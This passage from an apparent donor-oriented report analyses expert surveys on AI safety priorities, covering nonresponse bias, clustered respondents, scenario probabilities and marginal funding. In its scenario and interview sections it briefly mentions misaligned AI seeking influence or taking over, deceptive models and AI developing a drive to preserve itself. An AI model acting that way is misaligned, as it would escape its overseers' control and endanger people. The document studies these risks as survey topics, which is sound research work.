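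The researchers also estimated cost-effectiveness by dividing each project's importance by the effort it would take and by the number of existing projects plus one. This accounts directly for neglectedness, but it assumes that every existing project contributes equally, and the researchers could count only the projects they found. An online collection of AI security resources ranked first on cost-effectiveness with a score of 2.29, although its importance score was just 8.75, compared with 46.89 for the most important project. Protecting models with confidential computing, which keeps data and weights secure while a chip is using them, ranked fourth on importance but scored only 0.02 on cost-effectiveness.

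*AI Security Priorities* also has a disclosed financial conflict of interest. Several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing, and specifications for such testing came second on the published cost-effectiveness list. Reviewers with no financial interest in the recommendations checked the paper.

The IAPS survey's limit of $10 million and two years puts slow or expensive research at a disadvantage. Access control and interface hardening, which restricts who and what can reach a model's weights, had one of the highest mean scores for importance (4.75) but one of the lowest for tractability (2.75), and it ranked 44th. O'Brien and colleagues list nine areas with a large gap between the two scores. Six are in computer or hardware security, including confidential computing and protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software. For work of this kind they recommend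 larger programmes lasting two to five years. That may well be sensible, but respondents rated only what $10 million would do, so their answers don't show whether $100 million would do better.

The question also asks about "measurable" progress, which probably raises the ratings of evaluations because their purpose is to measure something. The answers are not much use to smaller donors, since $50,000 could achieve nothing in an area where $10 million would be well spent, for example if work can't start without a large computing cluster.

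### How the list shapes the ranking

Asking about narrow areas can show differences that a broad question would hide. Feature and circuit analysis, which studies which parts of a model represent particular concepts and how those parts work together, ranked 60th and had the second-highest level of disagreement in the survey. Validating and applying interpretability methods, which includes checking whether such findings are reliable, ranked 13th and had one of the lowest levels of disagreement. Both areas belong to the interpretability category, so mostly the same people probably rated them, and some groups giving higher scores than others can't explain much of the gap.

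The two areas differ by 0.95 points in importance, but this gap is uncertain. Its 95% interval is about −0.7 to 2.6 if the two areas' raters are treated as separate groups. Comparing each person's two ratings would give a more precise estimate, but the paper doesn't include individual ratings.

The experts disagreed about the importance of feature and circuit analysis. Only two sets of seven ratings fit the published mean (3.43) and variance: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 or 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. The mean is closest to "neutral" (3), but nobody gave that rating in either set.

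Since the survey, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has published an update, listed by Arb Research, that reports negative results for sparse autoencoders, a method of finding features, and a decision to give research on them lower priority. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, argues that evaluation methods and safety benchmarks are the field's most pressing open problems. Both fit the higher rating for validation, though one team's experience with one method doesn't show that all feature and circuit analysis is a poor investment.

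A survey that offered only "interpretability" as an option could not have revealed these differences. The seven interpretability areas have an average promise score of about 13.5, which would rank around 43rd, whereas interpretability tied for first place in AE Studio's survey. Grouping interview answers can also hide such differences. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports that interviewees asked how AI safety might prevent disaster focused most on a few very broad themes, such as technical solutions and sensible regulation.

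Any list of research areas also reflects the people who wrote it. The postdoctoral researcher who wrote *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* says his list is probably biased towards the areas he knows best. Arb Research includes "capability restraint" in the work it covers, but IAPS has no category for it. Respondents to the IAPS survey suggested 16 more research directions, which have no scores.

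O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as directional and as one piece of evidence among many. They received 53 responses, fewer than they had hoped for. They also point out that research had moved on by the time they published, raising new questions about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The survey closed in March 2025, so it doesn't cover experts' views on work started since.

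## What low response rates leave unknown

About one in ten of the researchers on the IAPS invitation list answered. How much the other nine matter depends on how far their views differ from those of the people who answered. For a mean rating,

nonresponse bias = (share who did not answer) × (mean of those who answered − mean of those who did not)

Suppose 10% of the people on a list answer and give a research area a mean importance of 4.4, while the other 90% would have given it 3.8. The mean for the whole list would be 0.1 × 4.4 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.86. The survey's mean is therefore 0.54 points too high, which is a large error in a ranking as close as the IAPS one.

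A bias that is the same for every area does not change the ranking. If the people who did not reply would have rated every area 0.6 lower than those who did, the order would stay the same. The ranking can be wrong when people's views of particular areas are related to whether they reply, for example if the researchers who think best of interpretability are too busy working on it to answer.

### What the answers alone can prove

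For a proportion, anyone can work out the most that the missing answers could change. Suppose an organiser asks 515 people whether they agree with a statement, and 53 answer, as in the IAPS survey. Of these, 42 agree, or about 80%. If all 462 others disagree, the share among everyone on the list is 42/515, or 8%. If they all agree, it is 504/515, or 98%. With a response rate r and a share p of respondents who agree, the bounds are

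lowest possible share = r × p

highest possible share = r × p + (1 − r)

With a response rate of r, the lowest and highest possible shares of the whole group that hold a view are always 1 − r apart, whatever the respondents say. Here the gap is 90 percentage points. The usual margin of error is much smaller, about 11 points either way, but it assumes the 53 respondents are a random sample of the 515.

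More respondents don't narrow the bounds unless the response rate rises too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which had 50 times as many respondents as the IAPS survey. Of the 1,329 who answered a question about AI safety research, 70% thought society should give it higher priority. The margin of error is about 2.5 points, but the bounds still run from 11% to 95% at a response rate of 15%.

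These bounds show how little can be concluded from the answers without an assumption about the people who did not respond. They are not a forecast. The figure would be 8% in the first example only if all 462 nonrespondents disagreed with a statement that four-fifths of respondents accepted, and nobody has a reason to expect that. A donor can narrow the range by stating her own assumption. If she is confident that between 60% and 90% of the nonrespondents would agree, the range for the whole list shrinks to between 62% and 89%.

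### Why a low rate is only a warning

*Nonresponse Rates and Nonresponse Bias in Household Surveys* (Robert Groves, 2006) reviewed the evidence on whether low response rates go with large biases, and *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (Groves and Emilia Peytcheva, 2008) analysed 59 studies. The response rate was a poor guide to the bias, which often varied more between questions in one survey than between surveys. This can happen under the formula because all the questions in a survey have roughly the same response rate, but the gap between respondents and nonrespondents differs from question to question. However, most of the surveys covered had response rates much higher than 10%, and at 10% nearly the whole gap becomes bias in the result.

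*Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combines humans and AI. Those who were likely to join had a more favourable view of AI than those who weren't (3.63 against 3.13), but the two groups had similar levels of education. If only those likely to join did so, the panel would represent people's education fairly but overstate how favourably they view AI. These were stated intentions, which people don't always act on.

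A refusal distorts the result most when the person refuses because of the opinion the survey is meant to measure. Someone who ignores an invitation because of a deadline distorts it much less, unless busy people think differently. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Having an opinion can also make people more likely to take part. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, and it acknowledges that mostly people with something to say agreed to take part, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

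Organisers often defend a low response rate by pointing out that other surveys did no better. O'Brien and colleagues describe their rate as roughly comparable to AI Impacts' 15%. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median rate of 26%, and about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) cites a much higher average of about 44% for online surveys. Such comparisons help readers judge how well an organiser recruited, but they don't help estimate the gap in the formula.

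### How AI Impacts looked for bias

The 2023 survey's organisers tried several ways to reduce nonresponse bias, then looked for any remaining bias.

They began with money. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one random 5% of their list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they offered everyone the reward, for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Payment helps most if it brings in people who have no particular interest in the topic. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, paid nothing when they emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in 2024. Only about 5% completed their survey, compared with 14% for AI Impacts, though the lists and the invitations differed as well. (Their published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started.)

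The AI Impacts team also described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's opinions would be less likely to affect whether they responded. But the emails linked to earlier surveys in the series and named AI Impacts, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe as focused on existential risk. A researcher who dislikes that focus could have recognised the sender and deleted the message. Hiding the topic is even harder when an organiser wants specialists to rate their own field, as in the IAPS survey.

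Next, the team compared 369 people who had answered with 589 who hadn't, using public information. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia. (In the journal version of 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues instead describe industry researchers as 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. At a response rate of 15%, the two statements are nearly equivalent.)

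A missing group changes the result only if its members would have answered differently. Researchers in industry and academia gave the same median probability of human extinction from AI, 5%, so the shortage of industry researchers probably had little effect on that answer. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. Suppose they made up 40% of the list and were 84% as likely as average to respond. They would then be about 34% of the respondents, and correcting for this would make the average date about eight months earlier (0.06 × 11 years).

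The survey paper *Skilled and Mobile* (2021) compared its respondents with 446 people who hadn't answered and found that the respondents were more often academics and had weaker publication records. Donors should therefore be careful about relying on surveys for questions that company researchers and senior people know most about, such as what AI companies would pay for anyway.

Public profiles rarely show how worried someone is about AI, which may matter more than any of these traits. The organisers of the first AI Impacts survey found only small differences between 406 respondents and 399 non-respondents, but they acknowledge in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) that they could not rule out bias from traits they had not measured. Grace and colleagues argue that people for whom the future of AI is an ideological issue can't have been a large part of the 2023 sample, because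 only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. That is fair, but a milder bias remains possible. Respondents who had thought a lot about extinction risk gave a median estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it, and nobody knows how much the non-respondents had thought about it.

### Hearing from the people who didn't answer

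Organisers can also compare early repliers with late ones. Someone who answers only after a third reminder almost didn't answer, so late repliers may resemble the people who never do. If an area's mean rating falls from 4.5 among those who reply at once to 4.3 after one reminder and 4.1 after two, the majority who never reply probably rate it lower still. If the mean stays the same, non-response is less likely to have biased it, though people who never reply may differ from even the latest repliers.

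O'Brien and colleagues sent reminders on 7, 15 and 21 January 2025, which would allow a comparison of early and late respondents. The comparison would have to leave out the 45 people they first contacted in February, who replied late because they were invited late.

A more direct method is to choose some non-respondents at random and try much harder to reach them. Müller and Bostrom did this with 28 people, urging them to respond by personal email, and got three replies. They had worried that sceptics were less likely to respond. All three expected human-level AI earlier than the mean of their group, but three replies are too few to settle the question.

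With enough money or persistence, the method can work very well. Suppose the organiser in the earlier example picks 40 of the 462 silent people at random and offers each of them $200 to answer. Thirty do, and 18 of those agree. Depending on how the ten who still refuse would have answered, between 45% and 70% of the 40 agree. Applying those figures to all 462 narrows the range for the full list from 8% to 98% down to 49% to 71%. The margin of error for a sample of 40 widens the new range by up to 14 points at each end. This is still a great improvement for $6,000, which a donor who wants better surveys could pay.

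### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in the same six conferences and journals as before. They received 2,052 replies, or 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, so it has roughly halved since 2016.

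The median probability of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. A change in who answers could produce such a rise even if nobody changed their mind. If the same people were on both lists and the least worried third of the 2023 respondents stopped answering, the response rate would fall from 15% to 10% and the new median would be the old 67th percentile. The dropouts are unlikely to have been so one-sided, but a donor can't assume that the whole increase reflects a change of opinion.

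The organisers also think the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts draws its list from. A higher response rate would not fix this, since people who don't publish there never receive an invitation. The IAPS list, which is mostly people who wrote key papers, has the same weakness.

Some organisers can calculate a response rate for only part of their sample. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts. Through the two trackable recruitment channels, 163 of 826 people (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so experts apparently came through other channels.

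### Respondents who work together

Ten replies from one organisation tell a donor less than ten replies from people who have never met. Colleagues read the same drafts, and employers tend to hire people who share their view of the problem. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of respondents from each employer, and ρ (rho) measures how alike colleagues' answers are. ρ is 0 if colleagues' answers are no more alike than those of people at different employers, and 1 if colleagues always give the same answer. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent replies that would give an equally precise mean.

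Suppose 50 people answer, ten from each of five employers, and the correlation between answers from the same employer (ρ) is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 50 replies estimate a mean about as precisely as 18 independent ones would. If the standard deviation is 1, the 95% margin of error for a mean rises from 0.28 to 0.46.

Only about ten of the 111 respondents to Field's survey of AI experts were safety researchers, and he recruited most of those through a single fellowship in Cambridge. The safety researchers firmly rejected the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, with a mean of 1.29 out of 5, compared with 2.93 among academics. Safety researchers in general may hold this view, or the fellowship may attract people who do. If all ten came from the fellowship and the correlation between their answers (ρ) were 0.3, they would count as fewer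 than three independent respondents.

If everyone in a field answered, the mean would describe the field's opinion exactly, even if colleagues tended to agree with each other. But a donor also wants to know whether that opinion is right, and a shared employer still matters then because colleagues can make the same mistake. An organiser can test how much the result depends on large employers by averaging the answers within each employer, then taking the mean of those averages. This requires asking people where they work, and some will refuse to say because the field is so small that an employer and a research area may together identify one person.

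## Surveys about how AI could cause a catastrophe

Research that guards against a particular threat is useful only if the threat is real and nobody else would have dealt with it. Several organisers have therefore asked researchers how AI is most likely to cause a catastrophe. The answers give a donor one of the three factors in this product:

reduction in risk = (probability of the threat) × (share of the threat that the work would remove) × (increase in the work's chance of success)

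The first factor is the probability that the threat leads to a catastrophe if the donor keeps the money. The second excludes any risk that other people would have removed anyway, and the third is how much the grant changes the probability that the work succeeds. Marginal usefulness is the product of these factors divided by the size of the grant.

A donor might see a 10% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI and a 3% chance of a catastrophic pandemic created with AI's help. For $1 million, she could fund either a method of detecting deceptive models or a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Because other teams are already building similar tools, the detection method would remove 10% of the takeover risk if it succeeded. Her grant would raise its chance of success by 2 percentage points. Screening would remove 40% of the pandemic risk if it succeeded, and her grant would raise its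 chance of success by 5 points.

detection: 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0002

screening: 0.03 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.0006

Screening reduces the risk three times as much, although takeover is the more likely threat. The donor should prefer the detection method only if she thinks a takeover is more than ten times as likely as the pandemic.

### The 2020 survey of risk scenarios

When Clarke and colleagues ran their survey, researchers had proposed several competing accounts of how AI might go wrong, mostly in blog posts. The organisations on their list included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. The 75 respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had happened:

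- "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's book: a single AI system with hostile goals "quickly becomes sufficiently capable for complete world domination", and the future contains very little of what we value.
- Part 2 of "What failure looks like", an essay by Paul Christiano: developers accidentally train multiple AIs to seek influence. Once these AIs are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
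- Part 1 of the same essay: AIs pursue "easy-to-measure goals, rather than the goals humans actually care about", and we permanently lose some influence over the future.
- War: developments in AI make a war between humans worse, and without them there would have been no catastrophe.
- Misuse: "intentional misuse of AI by one or more actors", other than in such a war.
- Other scenarios.

Respondents gave the five named scenarios similar probabilities on average, with medians between 10% and 12.5% and means between 15% and 18%. "Other scenarios" had a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. These figures are close to an equal split among the six options, about 17% each, which is what complete ignorance would produce. The median respondent put 50% on the first three scenarios combined, which also matches an equal split. If the organisers had listed two kinds of war and only one kind of misaligned AI,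 the averages might have looked quite different.

Few respondents split the probability equally, though. Some 64% gave at least three scenarios 10% or less, and each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Estimates for "Superintelligence" differed from the mean by an average of 13 points, compared with the roughly 28 points expected if respondents had formed six equal groups, each certain of a different scenario.

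The median estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario was about 11%, but respondents disagreed, with a lower quartile of 5% and an upper quartile of 20%. If two donors agree about everything else, an agenda that addresses only this scenario would be worth four times as much to the one who accepts the upper figure as to the one who accepts the lower.

Respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (as certain as they would be about a fair dice). Most (69%) had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since they entered the field, though some may have done so only because they had come to expect another catastrophe to happen first.

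The organisers concluded that more research on the scenarios would be valuable, especially on those that had received little attention. This gives donors a reason to consider funding research on threats as well as remedies. But as Clarke and colleagues acknowledge, people had already tried to settle these questions and still disagreed, so progress may be hard.

The survey's definition of a catastrophe included cases in which people use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. A reader on LessWrong objected that this mixed the risks of too much AI with those of too little, which call for very different action. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include both but should have made this clear to respondents.

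### From scenarios to priorities

One reader of the survey matched each scenario to a field of research that might prevent it, and calculated that work on cooperation would be about half as important as work on the harder parts of alignment. Clarke doubted that the results could support this conclusion, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one field could affect several scenarios. Better cooperation, for example, might make both war and misaligned AI less likely. He thought comparing specific plans would be much more useful.

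The reader replied that uncertainty is a reason to spread money across several fields, and that only better information would justify ignoring the survey. That is fair, but the calculation still covers only the first of the three factors to be multiplied.

If a project would reduce several threats, a donor can calculate the product for each threat and add the results. Removing a tenth of each of three equally likely threats is worth as much as removing three-tenths of one of them, if both projects are equally likely to succeed. The survey's medians differ by a factor of two at most, while the share of a threat that a project would remove and its chance of success can easily differ by a factor of ten between projects. The medians would therefore rarely change which project a donor should fund.

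### Two questions about the same risk

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger 2021). He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. He then asked how likely the same loss of value was to result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

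The second answer can be higher because research doesn't prevent every failure of this kind. Companies might ignore the results, or the problem might be impossible to solve. One respondent answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, explaining that technical research was "necessary but not sufficient". Another answered 20% to both. Both respondents expect enough technical research to prevent the same amount of harm, although they disagree widely about how likely AI is to go wrong. The first question is more useful for a donor who funds such research, because it roughly combines the probability of the threat with the share of it that research could remove.

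It still doesn't show what a grant would achieve. Bensinger's notes describe "enough" research as a huge effort by civilisation, such as ten thousand top researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years before artificial general intelligence arrives, which is more than any donor can fund. The share also can't be calculated directly from the two answers, because technical research may help with problems other than misalignment. One respondent answered 73% to the first question and 70% to the second for this reason.

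Several respondents said their figures depended on how they read the questions. One who answered 50% to the second question would have said about 15% on a narrower reading, and another would have dropped from 56% to 38% if they had taken the words literally. A third person's answer to the first question would have risen from 15% to about 30% if "research" included work done while building the AI. All three changes are larger than the 10-point gap between the two medians. Bensinger also asked readers to guess the results in advance in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, and one of them wrote that the explanatory note had "completely changed" their interpretation of the first question.

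Bensinger's own prediction was also wrong. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to his first question. Only 11 of the 19 respondents in that group did, although Bensinger thinks views may have changed since his prediction.

### Why similar groups gave different estimates

Respondents to the 2020 survey also estimated the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median was 10% and the mean 23%, well below the answers to Bensinger's second question. This is odd, because the 2020 question also covered war and misuse, and the two surveys went to several of the same organisations.

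The organisers of both surveys suggested that the different mix of respondents might partly explain the gap. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the 2020 survey. The five MIRI respondents' mean answer to the second question was 80%. Without them, the survey's mean would still be about 35%, so they explain only about a third of the gap.

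The answer format may have contributed too. Bensinger let people write in any probability, while the 2020 survey offered a list that began at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%. This list may have made low answers seem normal. The phrase "drastically less than it could have been" may also sound less extreme, and therefore more likely, than "existential catastrophe".

Another possibility is that people give lower estimates than they believe. One respondent to the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to outcomes that reputable colleagues would probably put at 10%, for fear of making the community look weird. This person gave the honest figure anyway, but had noticed their estimates getting lower in conversation with people who might find high ones off-putting. In the same discussion, another commenter pointed out that earlier anonymous surveys had produced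 lower figures than Bensinger's, so greater privacy could not fully explain the difference.

Respondents may also have felt pressure in the opposite direction. Bensinger acknowledges that they knew he considered the risk high, and that this might have influenced them. He removed their names before publishing the answers, but he could see the names himself. A donor who commissions a survey could avoid this by having someone with no known position on the risk collect the answers anonymously.

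*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's mean probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, and they picked a range rather than giving a number. The wording was also slightly different, and the surveys were more than two years apart. The totals don't show how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

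A donor choosing between two AI safety agendas doesn't need to know the overall level of risk. If every AI threat were half as likely as she thought, each agenda would be worth half as much and their ranking would stay the same. The overall level does matter when she compares AI safety with another cause, such as global health.

### What interviews add

One of the organisers of the 2020 survey later regretted asking so many narrow questions. The concepts were vague enough that respondents could interpret the same question differently without anyone noticing, and several readers had found the free-text answers the most interesting part. The organiser recommended considering interviews, where the interviewer can ask respondents what they mean.

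Euan McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR AI. He asked how AI might cause an existential catastrophe and which research would reduce the risk most. The most common scenario was takeover by misaligned AI, which seven people accepted to some degree and two explicitly argued against.

Several interviewees favoured work that addressed the threats they feared. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered deception the main danger and thought only mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, could rule it out. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law, feared that people would lose trust in banks, courts and other institutions if AI systems inside them didn't follow society's rules. She was studying whether AI can learn such rules.

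Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and was more worried about permanent extreme inequality, which she put at about 5%. She therefore wanted more open-source AI, so that elites wouldn't control the technology. Another interviewee saw the misuse of open-source models as the existential threat. A donor who saw only ratings of open-source AI would not have learned that the two disagreed about which threat mattered, or that work against one threat could make another worse.

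When asked about the most promising research, six interviewees named mechanistic interpretability and two spoke against it. Four favoured black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it, and four favoured governance research or technical work that supports it. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy thought that evaluations might provide up to 85% of what was needed and that researchers already knew how to make progress on them. She thought interpretability might provide all of it after some breakthroughs, but doubted there was enough time. She was weighing how much of the threat each approach could remove against its chance of success, and a single rating of "promise" doesn't separate the two.

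Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt both wanted more work on black-box evaluations relative to interpretability than there was at the time. AE Studio's survey, run a few months later, couldn't have shown this preference because it put evaluations and interpretability in the same category.

McLean's seventeen interviews can show which arguments exist in the field, but they are weak evidence of how many people accept each one. If six people favoured interpretability, the other eleven didn't necessarily reject it, because some topics never came up in their interviews. McLean also changed his questions as he went along and chose people partly for their seniority and variety of opinion. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many interviewees criticised it.

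Richard Ngo, one of the last people McLean interviewed, found a flaw in another question, which asked people to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to say what it had done. Ngo objected that this invites desperate gambles, such as trying to melt all the world's advanced computer chips. A plan that works once in a thousand attempts and backfires in nearly all the others is a valid answer, because people are told to assume success, which sets the chance of success in the product at 100%.

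### Later evidence

Respondents to the two surveys answered before ChatGPT was released, and the interviews ended in early 2024. All three are now useful mainly as a record of how researchers disagreed and how wording affects answers. Nobody appears to have asked safety researchers to divide probability among the 2020 scenarios again, though a poll of field leaders in early 2026 collected new estimates of the overall risk.

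Field's newer survey of AI experts explains some of the disagreement. He found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and thought others exaggerated catastrophic risks. The other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Field infers that better explanations of these concepts would help, but the correlation may instead arise because people who are already worried read more about them. Few of his respondents were safety researchers, so his results are weak evidence about how that group divides.

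*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows why a single estimate of overall risk is a poor guide to research. Two people can both put the risk at about 20%, one because they expect powerful AI that people have some chance of controlling and aligning, and the other because they expect AI that people probably can't control but that will most likely be well aligned anyway. The first person has more reason to fund work on control. According to the paper, nobody had yet asked experts to estimate these components separately.

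*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the largest recent source on threats. Its panel rated 24 risks in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings. This reduces some of the misunderstandings found in the earlier surveys, because people who read a question differently can discover this and correct their answers. Experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe from each risk over five years, first if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks and then if they adopted "pragmatic mitigations".

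The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of catastrophe above 10% without new measures, but only five with pragmatic mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Competitive dynamics, in which companies or states release unsafe systems because they are racing each other, had the same mean severity as dangerous capabilities (3.49 out of 5). The experts thought that mitigations could lower its probability of catastrophe from 16.6% to 10% or less, a reduction of about 40% or more. This reduction is a rough estimate of the second factor in the product, which the 2020 survey didn't ask about.

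However, a donor can't simply multiply these figures by the effect of a grant. Governments and AI companies would have to carry out many of the mitigations, and nobody told the experts what the measures would cost. The threshold for a catastrophe was also far lower than in 2020, at more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, which may help explain why environmental harm stayed above 10%. The panel was much broader than the AI safety field, and some of the survey's categories overlap. For example, AI that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the two probabilities would count part of the risk twice.

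## Asking field leaders where more resources should go

A donor may know which catastrophe researchers fear most without knowing whether work against it is short of money. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that runs conferences for effective altruists, asked about this more directly in connection with two invitation-only meetings it organised, one in 2023 and one in 2026. It asked leading people in the field which parts of the current effort should grow or shrink. But respondents could read the questions in quite different ways.

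### The 2026 Summit survey

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. CEA surveyed attendees in February 2026, before the meeting, and 59 let it publish their answers. The published results don't include the number who answered but withheld consent, so outsiders can't calculate a response rate. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote most of the report on the results, and the organisers checked its claims by hand.

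The attendees' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the estimates from 2020 and 2021, because the question covered all causes, not only AI. Respondents also differed in how they understood "disempowerment". One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be a bad outcome.

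The organisers then asked whether, "on the current margin", the community working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various risks and fields. The scale ran from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted it to get more or much more. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-term future good rather than only avoid catastrophe, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, the threat that much of the field formed around, averaged −0.14.

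That last figure is very close to zero. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1, the 95% interval for a random sample of 59 would run from −0.40 to +0.12 (±0.26 points). The figure for human takeover would still be clearly positive with the same margin.

The mean of −0.14 also combines two groups that disagreed. Attendees who saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. The median date was 2033, so at least 30 of the 59 were in the later group. If more of the guests had expected AGI early, the mean might well have been positive. The organisers didn't report why the two groups differed, but people with later dates may think that AI companies will have time to solve the problem without further help.

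The survey defines AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones. A donor who wants to follow the group that shares her timelines has to use that definition. If she expects AI to master office work by 2031 but robots to master manual work only by 2034, she belongs with the group that expects AGI later. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

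In another question, 58 attendees chose up to three of 14 sub-fields as the most important to give significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US came top. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people. If all 58 had chosen three at random, each sub-field would have received about 12 votes, so technical research did only somewhat worse than chance.

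### Growing everything or dividing a fixed sum

One commenter on the results found the question about the margin confusing and guessed that attendees had read it in two ways. Some may have assumed that the whole field would grow, and so voted for more of nearly everything. Others may have assumed a fixed total, where giving more to one risk means giving less to another.

Two people with identical beliefs could give opposite answers for this reason. Suppose misalignment work receives $100 million a year and work on human takeover $5 million. In each field, every doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good, but a doubling in misalignment adds ten times as much as a doubling in human takeover. The good done by one more dollar is then proportional to

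misalignment: 10 / 100 = 0.10

human takeover: 1 / 5 = 0.20

The best split gives misalignment ten times as much money as human takeover, because at that ratio an extra dollar does equal good in both fields.

| | Misalignment | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Current spending | $100 million | $5 million |
| Best split of the same $105 million | $95.5 million | $9.5 million |
| Best split if the total grows to $155 million | $140.9 million | $14.1 million |

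An attendee would answer "less" for misalignment if thinking of a fixed sum and "more" if thinking of a growing one. A mixture of both readings could easily explain the published result. If half the attendees assumed a growing budget and averaged +0.30, while the other half assumed a fixed sum and averaged −0.58, the overall mean would be (0.30 − 0.58) / 2 = −0.14. These group averages are invented, since nobody asked attendees how they had read the question.

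The example also shows why a low score doesn't mean that respondents think the work is useless. The person who answers "less" still wants misalignment to have ten times the budget of human takeover. They would move only $4.5 million, which cuts the large field by under 5% and nearly doubles the small one. Two attendees' comments judged what additional effort would achieve, given what others were already doing. One wrote that all the issues deserved much more support than they were getting and that their answers mainly reflected which seemed most neglected. The other wanted less of the community's effort to go to AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to deal with it, but saw those same agencies as a likely source of authoritarian risk.

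The sub-field question can be misread in a similar way. The results don't distinguish a person who would put technical research fourth from one who would close it down. "Significantly more" is also a high bar for a field that already employs hundreds of people. An attendee might not have chosen technical research because they thought governments and companies weren't using the results that already exist. *Best practices already exist*, an essay on AI governance, argues that political will is a tighter constraint than the supply of good safety practices. It draws on Ryan Greenblatt's description of roughly today's situation, in which perhaps ten people inside each AI company are trying to implement safety measures. If that is right, advocacy might do more good at the margin because it would put technical research to use.

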